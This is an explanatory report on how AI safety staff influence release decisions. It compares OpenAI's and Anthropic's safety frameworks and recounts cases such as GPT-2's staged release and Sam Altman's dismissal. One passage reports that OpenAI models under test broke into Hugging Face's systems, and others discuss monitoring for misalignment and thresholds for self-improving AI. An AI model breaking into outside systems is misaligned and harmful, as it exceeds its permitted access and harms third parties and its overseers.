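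Ethics staff who lack formal power need an executive sponsor. One former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would support her team if it got in the way of a launch. Where executives did support the work, participants in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues reported larger budgets, more staff and help in arguments with product leaders. This support could disappear quickly. Several of the 26 participants lost their jobs in layoffs, some before the study began and others after their interviews.

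Reorganisations can also unintentionally separate staff from their allies. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and could not find out which projects earlier teams had tried. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but ethics staff who depend on personal relationships have to start again whenever the people they know move. The evidence on reorganisations is older and more limited than the evidence on incentives, because *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* doesn't cover them.

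### What objecting costs the objector

When a company has no regular procedure for objections, the person who raises one bears more of the risk. Dave told Ali and colleagues that he had started the ethics work at a previous employer and left because he expected to be the one who discovered a problem just before or after a launch. He would then have had to become a whistleblower, with no protection he could see. Other interviewees said that women and members of minorities faced more of this pressure, partly because their own experience of discrimination made them feel obliged to speak.

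The problem extends beyond ethics teams. *It's about power*, by Widder and colleagues, found that even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, and that insecure personal circumstances and company incentives held them back. Its sample is useful because it includes people at non-profits, contractors and firms outside the technology industry. The paper concludes that workers need collective power to resolve ethical problems, as well as training to recognise them.

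A newer survey suggests that such concerns are common. Researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo analysed 2024 survey answers from 421 software developers. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Regret is a weak measure here, because a developer can regret a project without having objected to it.

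### What worked

The people Ali and colleagues interviewed said it worked best to involve ethics staff while a team was still designing a product, because their suggestions could then shape it without disrupting the schedule. A small minority worked at companies that made this routine by requiring product teams to complete an impact assessment at the start. If the assessment identified a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve the product. Participants usually liked this arrangement. Some doubted that a checklist would change much by itself, but thought it would at least bring in an expert who could ask further questions.

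Ahlawat and colleagues describe a review procedure that began as voluntary, when ethics staff had to chase product teams to take part. The ethics staff improved the procedure while the teams got used to it, and then leaders made it compulsory. At companies with mature reviews, product teams submitted test results and risk assessments before each release, and senior leaders read them closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked. Reviewers could require essential changes before a release and schedule less urgent ones for later versions. Safety staff who can't yet win a binding review might therefore accept a voluntary one as a first step, if an executive is willing to make it compulsory later.

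The structures that Rakova and colleagues found helpful in 2019 were similar, though still uncommon:

- review boards inside the company, and a route for taking problems to management
- release rules that teams followed consistently
- procedures for holding teams to what they had promised
- ethics roles inside product groups or in close contact with lawyers.

More than half of the 26 interviewees worked alone, and 11 did the work on top of their official jobs. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use. The volunteers won resources with evidence from these investigations after a general appeal to principle had failed.

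Staff without such structures relied on someone else's authority. Legal risk was the most effective argument in the interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues, and one participant said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any number of unhappy executives. A public scandal also helped. During elections or periods of unrest, product teams let ethics staff intervene more forcefully, and one engineer's emergency tool for sorting sensitive content became a permanent project. Other staff avoided the word "ethics" and offered to help make a better product.

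These arguments work only for some problems. A product manager on an ethics team said that if a fairness problem carried no near-term legal risk and fixing it would seriously hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road". Staff learned to anticipate this and asked for less. A severe but speculative danger from a frontier model could go unaddressed for the same reason if no law covers it and no customer has complained.

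The survey by Smith and colleagues gives some numerical support for the importance of leadership and written rules. About 80% of respondents had taken at least one step towards using generative AI responsibly. The most common was protecting private data, at 47%. Only 14% had deliberately attacked a system to find its weaknesses (red teaming). People whose leaders were committed to responsible AI were more likely to report each practice in the survey, and so were people whose companies had principles or a policy. Clear incentives were associated mainly with expensive practices, such as audits and bias testing.

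The paper reports that a company policy on generative AI made red teaming about 14 times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 10% of people without a policy did red teaming, their odds would be one to nine. Odds 14 times as high would mean that about 61% of people with a policy did it, roughly six times the rate without one. The survey also doesn't show that the policy caused the testing, because a company that already wanted to test its systems might also write a policy. Only a fifth of respondents worked in information technology, so many were probably using AI that another company had built.

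Some practitioners wanted much more than a review. After their interviews, Rakova and colleagues held a workshop in which 13 small groups considered an imaginary AI company. Several groups recommended full stop power, in the form of a veto that would let any individual employee, oversight committee, investor or board member end work on a system without being overruled. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, and they did not need a chief executive to approve the idea. The approval committees that Ali and colleagues heard about are the closest to such a veto in practice, but the study does not report whether an executive could overrule them.

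## What the companies' written rules grant

Several groups in that workshop wanted any employee to be able to end work on a dangerous system. The published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic don't give employees this power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its safety framework, dates from September 2023 and reached its ninth version in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December 2023. OpenAI replaced it in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026.

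At both companies, executives make the final decision on a release, and most safety staff can only examine the evidence and advise. The exception is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, who decides jointly with the chief executive. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Their main power is to choose directors.

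| Rules | Who reviews | What reviewers can do | Who decides | Escape clause | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Safety Advisory Group | Recommend | Chief executive or designee; the board may reverse | None for rivals' releases | Chief executive or designee, after the group's advice; the board may reverse |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Recommend, and settle which models the rules cover | Chief executive or designee; the board may reverse | OpenAI may lower safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones, within limits | Chief executive or designee, after the group's advice; the board may reverse |
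| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts, then colleagues who criticise their draft | Put the assessment and the criticism before the decision-makers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the trust if rivals' risks play a major role | A duty to delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards | The board, after consulting the trust, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer |

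### What OpenAI's board learns without asking

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive already had the final say and could decide without the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 revision kept that arrangement but changed how much information the board routinely receives.

Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, the Preparedness team, which ran the danger tests, sent a monthly report to the advisory group, the executives and the board. The board was also to receive documents on decisions "without needing to proactively ask", and executives were to consult it when they appointed the advisers. The 2025 version contains none of these provisions. Instead, the board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports. A director who has to ask for reports must first suspect that something is wrong, so she may miss a growing risk that monthly reports might have revealed.

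Employees and outsiders also lost some access. In 2023 OpenAI planned to make reports and decisions visible inside the company, with redactions. Employees now have to request a summary. The company had also promised independent third-party audits of its test results, at intervals set by the advisory group or when the executives or the board asked. In 2025 it promised outside testing only if it judged that a release warranted it, and "when available and feasible".

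The revision gave the advisers some new powers in return. They approve the threat models, which are descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm, and they have the final say on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework. Aghion and Tirole would expect a chief executive to delegate decisions like these, which rarely block a launch. The decisions still matter, because a model outside the framework never gets a Capabilities Report. But the advisers serve one-year terms, so an executive who finds one of them troublesome can appoint somebody else when the term ends instead of dismissing her.

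In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). OpenAI's 2023 rules named the team and listed its tasks. The 2025 version doesn't mention it, so the company could dissolve the team without amending the rules. The work may continue elsewhere, but the reorganisation shows that a team has little protection if the rules don't name it.

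The board's committee may have more power than the framework gives it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, wrote that the committee "supposedly has an effective approval right" over the company's actions, including the power to halt a model's release. This would be considerably stronger than the framework's power to reverse a decision, because a release could not go ahead until the directors approved it, whereas under the framework it can proceed unless they intervene.

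### One release condition in two versions

The condition for releasing a dangerous model changed more than who applied it. In 2023 OpenAI rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Testers ran the same tests before and after adding safeguards, and OpenAI could release the model only if the second rating was medium or lower.

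Suppose a new model can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, its first rating is high. OpenAI then adds filters, and testers try the questions again using the best tricks they know. If the model still gives substantial help, its rating stays high and OpenAI is not allowed to release it. OpenAI could perhaps release it to a few trusted laboratories, because the rules counted restricted access as a possible safeguard.

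Under the 2025 rules, the same model counts as High regardless of its filters. OpenAI may release it once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The advisers review each route to harm and the evidence that something blocks it. That evidence can include how quickly staff fix a known way around the filters, or how many accounts an attacker can open before anyone notices.

OpenAI had a good technical reason for this change. Its change log calls the old method, which repeated the capability tests on the safeguarded model, "flawed". A model that refuses every test question looks harmless until somebody finds a wording it will answer, and testing the model alone cannot measure whether the company would catch that person. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new version as setting stronger requirements for sufficiently minimising a risk.

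The change nevertheless made disputes harder for safety staff to win. In 2023, a tester could show that the second rating was high and that the rules allowed medium at most. In 2025, she has to argue that the safeguards are insufficient, and an executive can disagree without misreading any result. Executives had the final decision on ratings under the old rule too, but one who wanted to launch would have had to dispute a particular rating and leave a record of doing so.

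Some parts of the 2025 version are stricter. In 2023 a model reached the critical level in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit serious flaws "across all software projects" without human help. The 2025 version says "in many hardened real-world critical systems", a threshold a model could reach much sooner. OpenAI also began to require safeguards against misalignment, in which a model causes harm on its own initiative, before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that cybersecurity is the only area in which the framework requires such safeguards.

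By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked areas, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI had decided to track only harms that were plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It argued that persuasion did not meet these criteria and mostly needed society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He also cited a recommendation generated by OpenAI's model o3 to reinstate the category, although a model's output is not much evidence either way.

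A year later, OpenAI brought back part of the subject by including "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, sets no graded risk levels for manipulation, and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. Safety staff who worry about persuasion can therefore cite a document again, but they have no risk score that would delay a launch.

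### When a rival goes first

The 2025 framework also added the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards after a rival's release. The Decoder covered the clause at the time, in an article that also mentioned reports of much shorter safety reviews.

When the advisers judge in the ordinary review whether safeguards are sufficient, they also take into account the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning what other companies' dangerous models already make possible. The clause's conditions, such as a public announcement, do not apply to this review. An adviser could therefore accept a weaker filter because a competitor has none, and it is not clear that OpenAI would have to announce that it had used the clause. The framework does not specify how much weight the baseline should get.

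A hypothetical case shows the problem with this reasoning. A rival releases an unprotected model, and the yearly chance of a severe attack rises from 1% to 5%. OpenAI then relaxes its own filters. This raises the chance to only 5.2%, because attackers can already use the rival's model, and OpenAI calls the increase insignificant. If five more companies do the same, the chance passes 6%. Each company may have assessed its own contribution correctly, and none has a reason to restore its filters first.

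### A duty to halt, and another rewrite

The firmest rule in OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to models at the Critical level. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The people who want to continue must therefore produce those specifications first, whereas elsewhere safety staff have to justify a delay.

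*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observed that OpenAI had not written the standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. The halt would end when the company specified a standard, and the executives waiting to continue would approve it. They also decide whether a model has reached the Critical level.

In August 2026, after testing an upcoming model, Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that it had Critical capability in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The title refers to a July incident in which OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.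 OpenAI gave the broader reason that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

OpenAI also adopted some expensive measures immediately. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company had made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which added roughly 20% to their computing needs. A company does not take on that expense just to look careful, but the breach had made the risk obvious to executives as well as to safety staff.

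By November OpenAI was describing a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and again before public release. This goes further than the 2025 framework, which covers only some internal uses. But that framework sends every covered model to the Safety Advisory Group, whereas OpenAI now wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The wording comes from a blog post and may be loose. If OpenAI means it literally, more models go through a review, but the group is no longer guaranteed to see them.

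### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic's main document for these decisions is the Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months to assess the dangers of all its current models. Internal experts draft it and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release.

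Anthropic requires that both decision-makers receive the colleagues' criticism together with the report, and that the board and the trust receive it afterwards. This is one of the most useful written concessions for safety staff, because the directors will see that someone objected even if the chief executive dismisses the objection. OpenAI's directors can require reports, but under its framework they don't receive staff criticism by default.

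The officer's role comes close to a power to stop training or a release, since she approves decisions on both, reviews major contracts and monitors whether the policy has enough resources. But the policy has no rule for disagreements between her and the chief executive, or for who may dismiss her. If the chief executive can replace an officer who refuses to sign, he can get around her refusal, though he might hesitate because the board would probably ask why she left.

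The board and the trust ordinarily learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. But they must approve it when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. The company must then also publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected the decision. This is a better design than OpenAI's ordinary review because an executive who uses a rival as an excuse needs approval from more people. However, the requirement applies only if somebody admits that the rival played a "major role".

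Anthropic doesn't have to publish a Risk Report before every launch. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. Its staff may therefore use such a model for weeks before anyone outside the company reads about the risks.

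### The pledge to pause

When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it described the policy's central promise as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The promise was already somewhat flexible. Under version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, if a model needed stronger protections than Anthropic could put in place immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until those protections were ready. A safety employee could still argue that the company had to wait if it had no acceptable interim measures.

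Version 3.0 ended the unconditional promise in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two can differ a lot. One threshold concerns models that could replace the few specialists able to design new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers show even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal or misuse such a model. Anthropic itself promises to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now, apply them to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers.

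A duty to delay survives in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their effect on AI research.

- Anthropic is ahead: it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- Everyone else is careful: it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

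A close race with at least one careless competitor falls between these, and there Anthropic has no duty to wait. The duty can also lapse during a delay. Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model in March, cannot yet show that it is safe, and holds it back because nobody else is close. In June a rival announces a similar model with weak safeguards. Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so the rule stops requiring it to wait, although its own model is no safer than in March.

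Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. That could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In April it clarified that it may also pause in other circumstances, and the policy now commits it to "strongly consider" doing so.

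The argument has some force, because a pause by one company does little good if customers and researchers move to its rivals. But any developer that thinks it is more responsible than the rest can make the same argument, and probably most of them do think so. The argument also holds only if what Anthropic learns by staying in front outweighs the pressure its models put on other developers. Outsiders would need to see the company's private research to check that, and even then they might not agree.

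Critics can also point to the timing. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The new policy took effect two weeks later. A rewrite of that size must have begun well before the report, so the sequence doesn't prove a motive, but the company did drop the promise when keeping it was more likely to become burdensome.

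A safety employee could once make her case by pointing to missing safeguards and citing the rule. Now she also needs evidence of what other companies are building and how well they protect it, and executives know more about that than she does.

### What counts as highly capable

The duty to delay begins when a model is highly capable. Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and the cause is probably automated research.

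The policy defines this acceleration as twice the progress in the same time. If developers normally achieve a ninefold improvement in a year, they would have to achieve an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in that year. Anthropic compares the rate of progress both with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI.

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. In April it clarified that it meant the speed of progress in AI abilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July it clarified that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools doubled the speed of research while a shortage of chips halved it, because overall progress would stay the same. Anthropic argues that such a balance could continue indefinitely, whereas the threshold is supposed to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

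That is a reasonable reading of the threshold's purpose. It also means that models could do a large share of Anthropic's research without triggering the duty to delay, as long as the company still needed some of its human researchers and overall progress did not double. A safety employee who thought the models were already dangerous at that point would have to persuade the company to delay.

### Reporting a breach and proving one

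Anthropic's staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to her, and if the complaint is about the officer, one of the choices must be a board member. The board hears about all reports every quarter, including those the company found unsubstantiated. Anthropic also promises to protect staff who make reports from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep employees from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI's framework is vaguer. It lets any employee raise concerns and commits the company to investigate "appropriately", but does not require regular reports to the board.

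A good reporting channel is less useful if hardly anything counts as a breach. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, for instance, lists goals for security and other protections, which the company describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments". By April 2026 it had met two of them, launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. If the company misses a goal, it has to admit this publicly, but an employee cannot report the miss as a violation. Neither company guarantees its safety staff a fixed budget or share of computing power in these documents.

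The 2024 revision of Anthropic's policy had already removed several conditions that an outsider could have checked. The old text required teams to use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, and to leave a sixfold safety margin before a danger threshold. Anthropic then admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and explained that nobody could yet calculate it with confidence. It replaced both figures with general requirements. Anthropic may well be right about the science, and staff should not have to meet a meaningless number, but they lost two figures they could have cited in a dispute.

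Outsiders cannot tell from a written rule, even a precise one, whether anyone followed it. OpenAI's framework sets no minimum testing time, so a company that shortened its reviews, as The Decoder's article mentioned, could still comply with every sentence. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside check of its main procedures about once a year. A checker could establish that the criticism reached the chief executive with the report, but the check does not cover the merits of decisions. Neither company has to publish how often its executives rejected a safety recommendation, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the reviewers prevail, even if they read every version of the rules.

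### Who may change the rules

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation. The chief executive can reject it, and the board can reverse the decision. Changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* go through the legal department, and OpenAI presents important ones to the board's committee "for oversight". OpenAI must publish them within 30 days of the update, so employees may have to work under a new rule before the public can object to it.

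Anthropic's directors must approve every change to its policy after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. These protections are better than OpenAI's, but they did not preserve the pledge to pause. The chief executive and the officer also propose the changes to the policy that governs their own decisions.

Amendments have both expanded and narrowed what the rules grant. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Until July, all staff with regular clearance had access to the completely unredacted reports. Anthropic then narrowed that access to at least 200 employees, saying that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The remaining staff still get a version with minimal redactions. The policy doesn't specify who chooses these employees,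 or whether they must include the people most likely to object.

Safety staff can sometimes use one company's rules to improve another's. OpenAI acknowledges that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's safety framework helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection, and could match that protection at comparable or lower cost, it has committed to making a significant effort to do so. An Anthropic employee who hears of a better filter elsewhere can cite that commitment, but the company does not have to delay a release while she gets the filter built.

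## Release decisions from 2014 to 2025 that tested staff conditions

Outsiders usually learn whether a company kept its promises only when somebody involved describes a particular release. Several people did so in the spring of 2026, when a California jury heard Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, accuses the company of abandoning its charitable purpose, and OpenAI says he is mainly trying to undermine a rival, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His lawyers called witnesses who distrusted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, so the testimony covers failures much more fully than releases that went well.

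In some of these cases, founders or directors set the conditions. They had more power than ordinary safety staff, so they probably enforced more than most employees could.

### DeepMind's terms of sale

When Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind's founders could refuse to sell, which gave them leverage that no safety employee has. They wanted an ethics board and a limit on military use of their technology. Google agreed to the board, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reported it as part of the deal. The 2026 commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* treats the military limit as a condition of the sale too, but the companies never published the contract, so outsiders don't know whether the limit covered all of Google or only DeepMind's own work, or whether it had an end date.

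The ethics board stayed secret too. The Guardian repeatedly asked both companies who sat on it and what it discussed, and got one on-the-record answer. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said the board had convened and was "progressing very well", and that its discussions were confidential because it was an internal body.

DeepMind later tried to negotiate a more independent corporate structure. In 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over, according to a Wall Street Journal story excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). He added that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its applications. The story relied on unnamed people familiar with the call. DeepMind's spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored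 various structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy" and the "full support" of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Once the founders sold the company, they could no longer make their strongest threat. They could still resign or complain, but they could not take the company back. No outside party could read the contract and object, so Google faced little public pressure when senior executives took over the ethics review.

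The military limit seems to have fared no better. According to the same commentary, Google had agreed by 2026 to let the US Department of War use its models for essentially any purpose, including autonomous weapons. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes its writer's attempt to prevent such a deal from inside the company. This doesn't prove that Google broke the 2014 contract, whose wording may have allowed the deal.

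In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), three unnamed engineers said DeepMind was still losing independence that August. Hassabis had just given up the chief executive's title, and Google had not appointed a successor. A Google spokesperson described the change as an expanded role for him, focused on science and long-term strategy.

### GPT-2 and a condition the developer set for itself

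In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, and withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce deceptive material. No law or customer required this. OpenAI released larger versions in stages while its staff and outside researchers studied how people used the smaller ones. The sizes below are in parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training.

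| Release in 2019 | Size of the version |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters (OpenAI first gave 117 million) |
| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model |

OpenAI kept to the plan for nine months, and when it released the full model it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Anyone could look for the download to check whether the company was still withholding the model. But OpenAI had published no score or finding required before the next stage, so it could decide at each point that it had waited long enough.

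A developer that delays a release alone also risks others catching up. Two students matched GPT-2's performance within months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. The article presents the episode as evidence that safety warnings can work as marketing, since the announcement brought OpenAI enormous attention. It may have had that effect even if OpenAI didn't intend it. Either way, OpenAI had little to lose by waiting, because it had no business that depended on selling GPT-2. Aghion and Tirole's theory that bosses give away the decisions that matter least to them would predict a concession here and more resistance once the models earned money.

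### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

By 2022 OpenAI's models were earning money, and Microsoft, its main investor, was building them into its own products. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of OpenAI's models. Formally, the board had more power than OpenAI's later Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations, because releases were supposed to wait for the board's approval.

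Later in 2022, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on users in India through its search engine, Bing, without the joint board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

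Keach Hagey, reporting for the Wall Street Journal, places more of the blame on Altman, according to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #12*. In this version, Altman allowed Microsoft to run the test without approval and did not tell OpenAI's directors about the breach. The two accounts are partly compatible, since OpenAI could have advised against the test, then tolerated it and kept quiet. They differ on whether OpenAI could have stopped Microsoft, which matters for the design of a joint board. If Microsoft already had the model and could ignore a refusal, the board needed a contractual penalty or control over access to the model, but neither appears in any of these accounts.

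OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the joint board had decided. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book. Toner could catch the discrepancy because someone could check what the joint board had approved.

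### What Altman said about GPT-4 Turbo

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 from 2023, was about whether it needed the joint board's review at all. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). According to thezvi's summary of Hagey, the model was GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI's head lawyer denied having given that advice.

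It is less clear whether the model then had a safety review. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without one, according to Piedmont Exedra. In court, Molo asked an expert on nonprofit governance to assume this was true and say what a board should do about it. The expert replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was in no position to confirm the facts. Murati's reported answers concern what Altman told her and don't establish whether the review took place. thezvi assumes that it did not, and considers skipping it "not crazy" in itself, unlike misreporting a lawyer's advice.

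Retellings have added to the confusion. According to an article carried by Sarkari Forms, former director Tasha McCauley testified that Altman's false statement concerned a launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India. The article appears to merge the Turbo dispute with Microsoft's test a year earlier.

Murati now runs an AI company that competes with OpenAI, which gives her some reason to be harsh. But she testified under penalty of perjury, and she was not hostile to Altman on every point. The worrying part of her account for safety staff is that getting around the joint board took only an executive's claim that the rule did not apply. Nobody had to overrule the reviewers or argue that the model was safe, and a colleague had to ask the lawyers to find out that the claim was wrong.

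### The directors' last resort

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, which no safety employee can do. They dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but he returned within days.

The directors had relied on insiders for their evidence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, compiled roughly seventy pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary. He sent them to fellow directors as disappearing messages, according to an unofficial summary of the New Yorker investigation by Farrow and Marantz (2026), *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*. His memos alleged that Altman had deceived colleagues about internal safety protocols, among other things. Much of the material came from Murati. In thezvi's reading of Hagey, the directors then said very little in public because they wanted to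 protect her. They did not even explain their reasons to Murati when they asked her to become interim chief executive.

Murati did not support Altman's dismissal. She testified that he had been "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her, but she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she said, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Many employees took Altman's side, Microsoft intervened, and the directors gave way. Hirschman's theory fits the outcome well, but with the roles reversed. The employees made a credible threat to leave, which would have been expensive for the company, and they used it against the people trying to oversee the company.

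Toner and McCauley left the board, and Toner later publicly explained more of the directors' reasons. On a podcast in May 2024, she said that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Silicon UK), and that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she repeated the claim about Twitter under oath two years later. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the launch. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her testimony would carry less weight without Toner's similar account.

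OpenAI replies that the dismissal had little to do with safety. The new directors commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found in March 2024 that trust had broken down between Altman and the old board. The firm concluded that the old directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. thezvi, who thinks the directors were right to dismiss him, agrees that existential risk was not the reason and points to dishonesty and mistreatment of staff.

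Honesty and safety overlap here, because some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety reviews. McCauley testified that the board's structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." A director with those doubts cannot use a power over releases well, because she does not know which releases need her attention.

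Dismissing the chief executive was also a clumsy way to enforce a release procedure. It put the whole company at risk, so the directors could hardly have threatened it over a single skipped review. A narrower power to hold back one product would have been less disruptive to use and easier to explain to employees. In December, less than a month after Altman's return, OpenAI published its first *Preparedness Framework*, which let the board reverse release decisions (Tong, *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*). By then the two directors who had pushed hardest for oversight were gone. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that their successors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

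Fortune (2024) described an op-ed in which Toner and McCauley argued that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years, which looked like the most generous promise any developer has made to its safety staff.

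The team reportedly received 1% to 2%, but that figure comes from the unofficial summary of Farrow and Marantz's investigation and deserves some caution. Leike gave no percentage when he resigned in May 2024, but he publicly confirmed the general problem. In a thread quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left in the same week.

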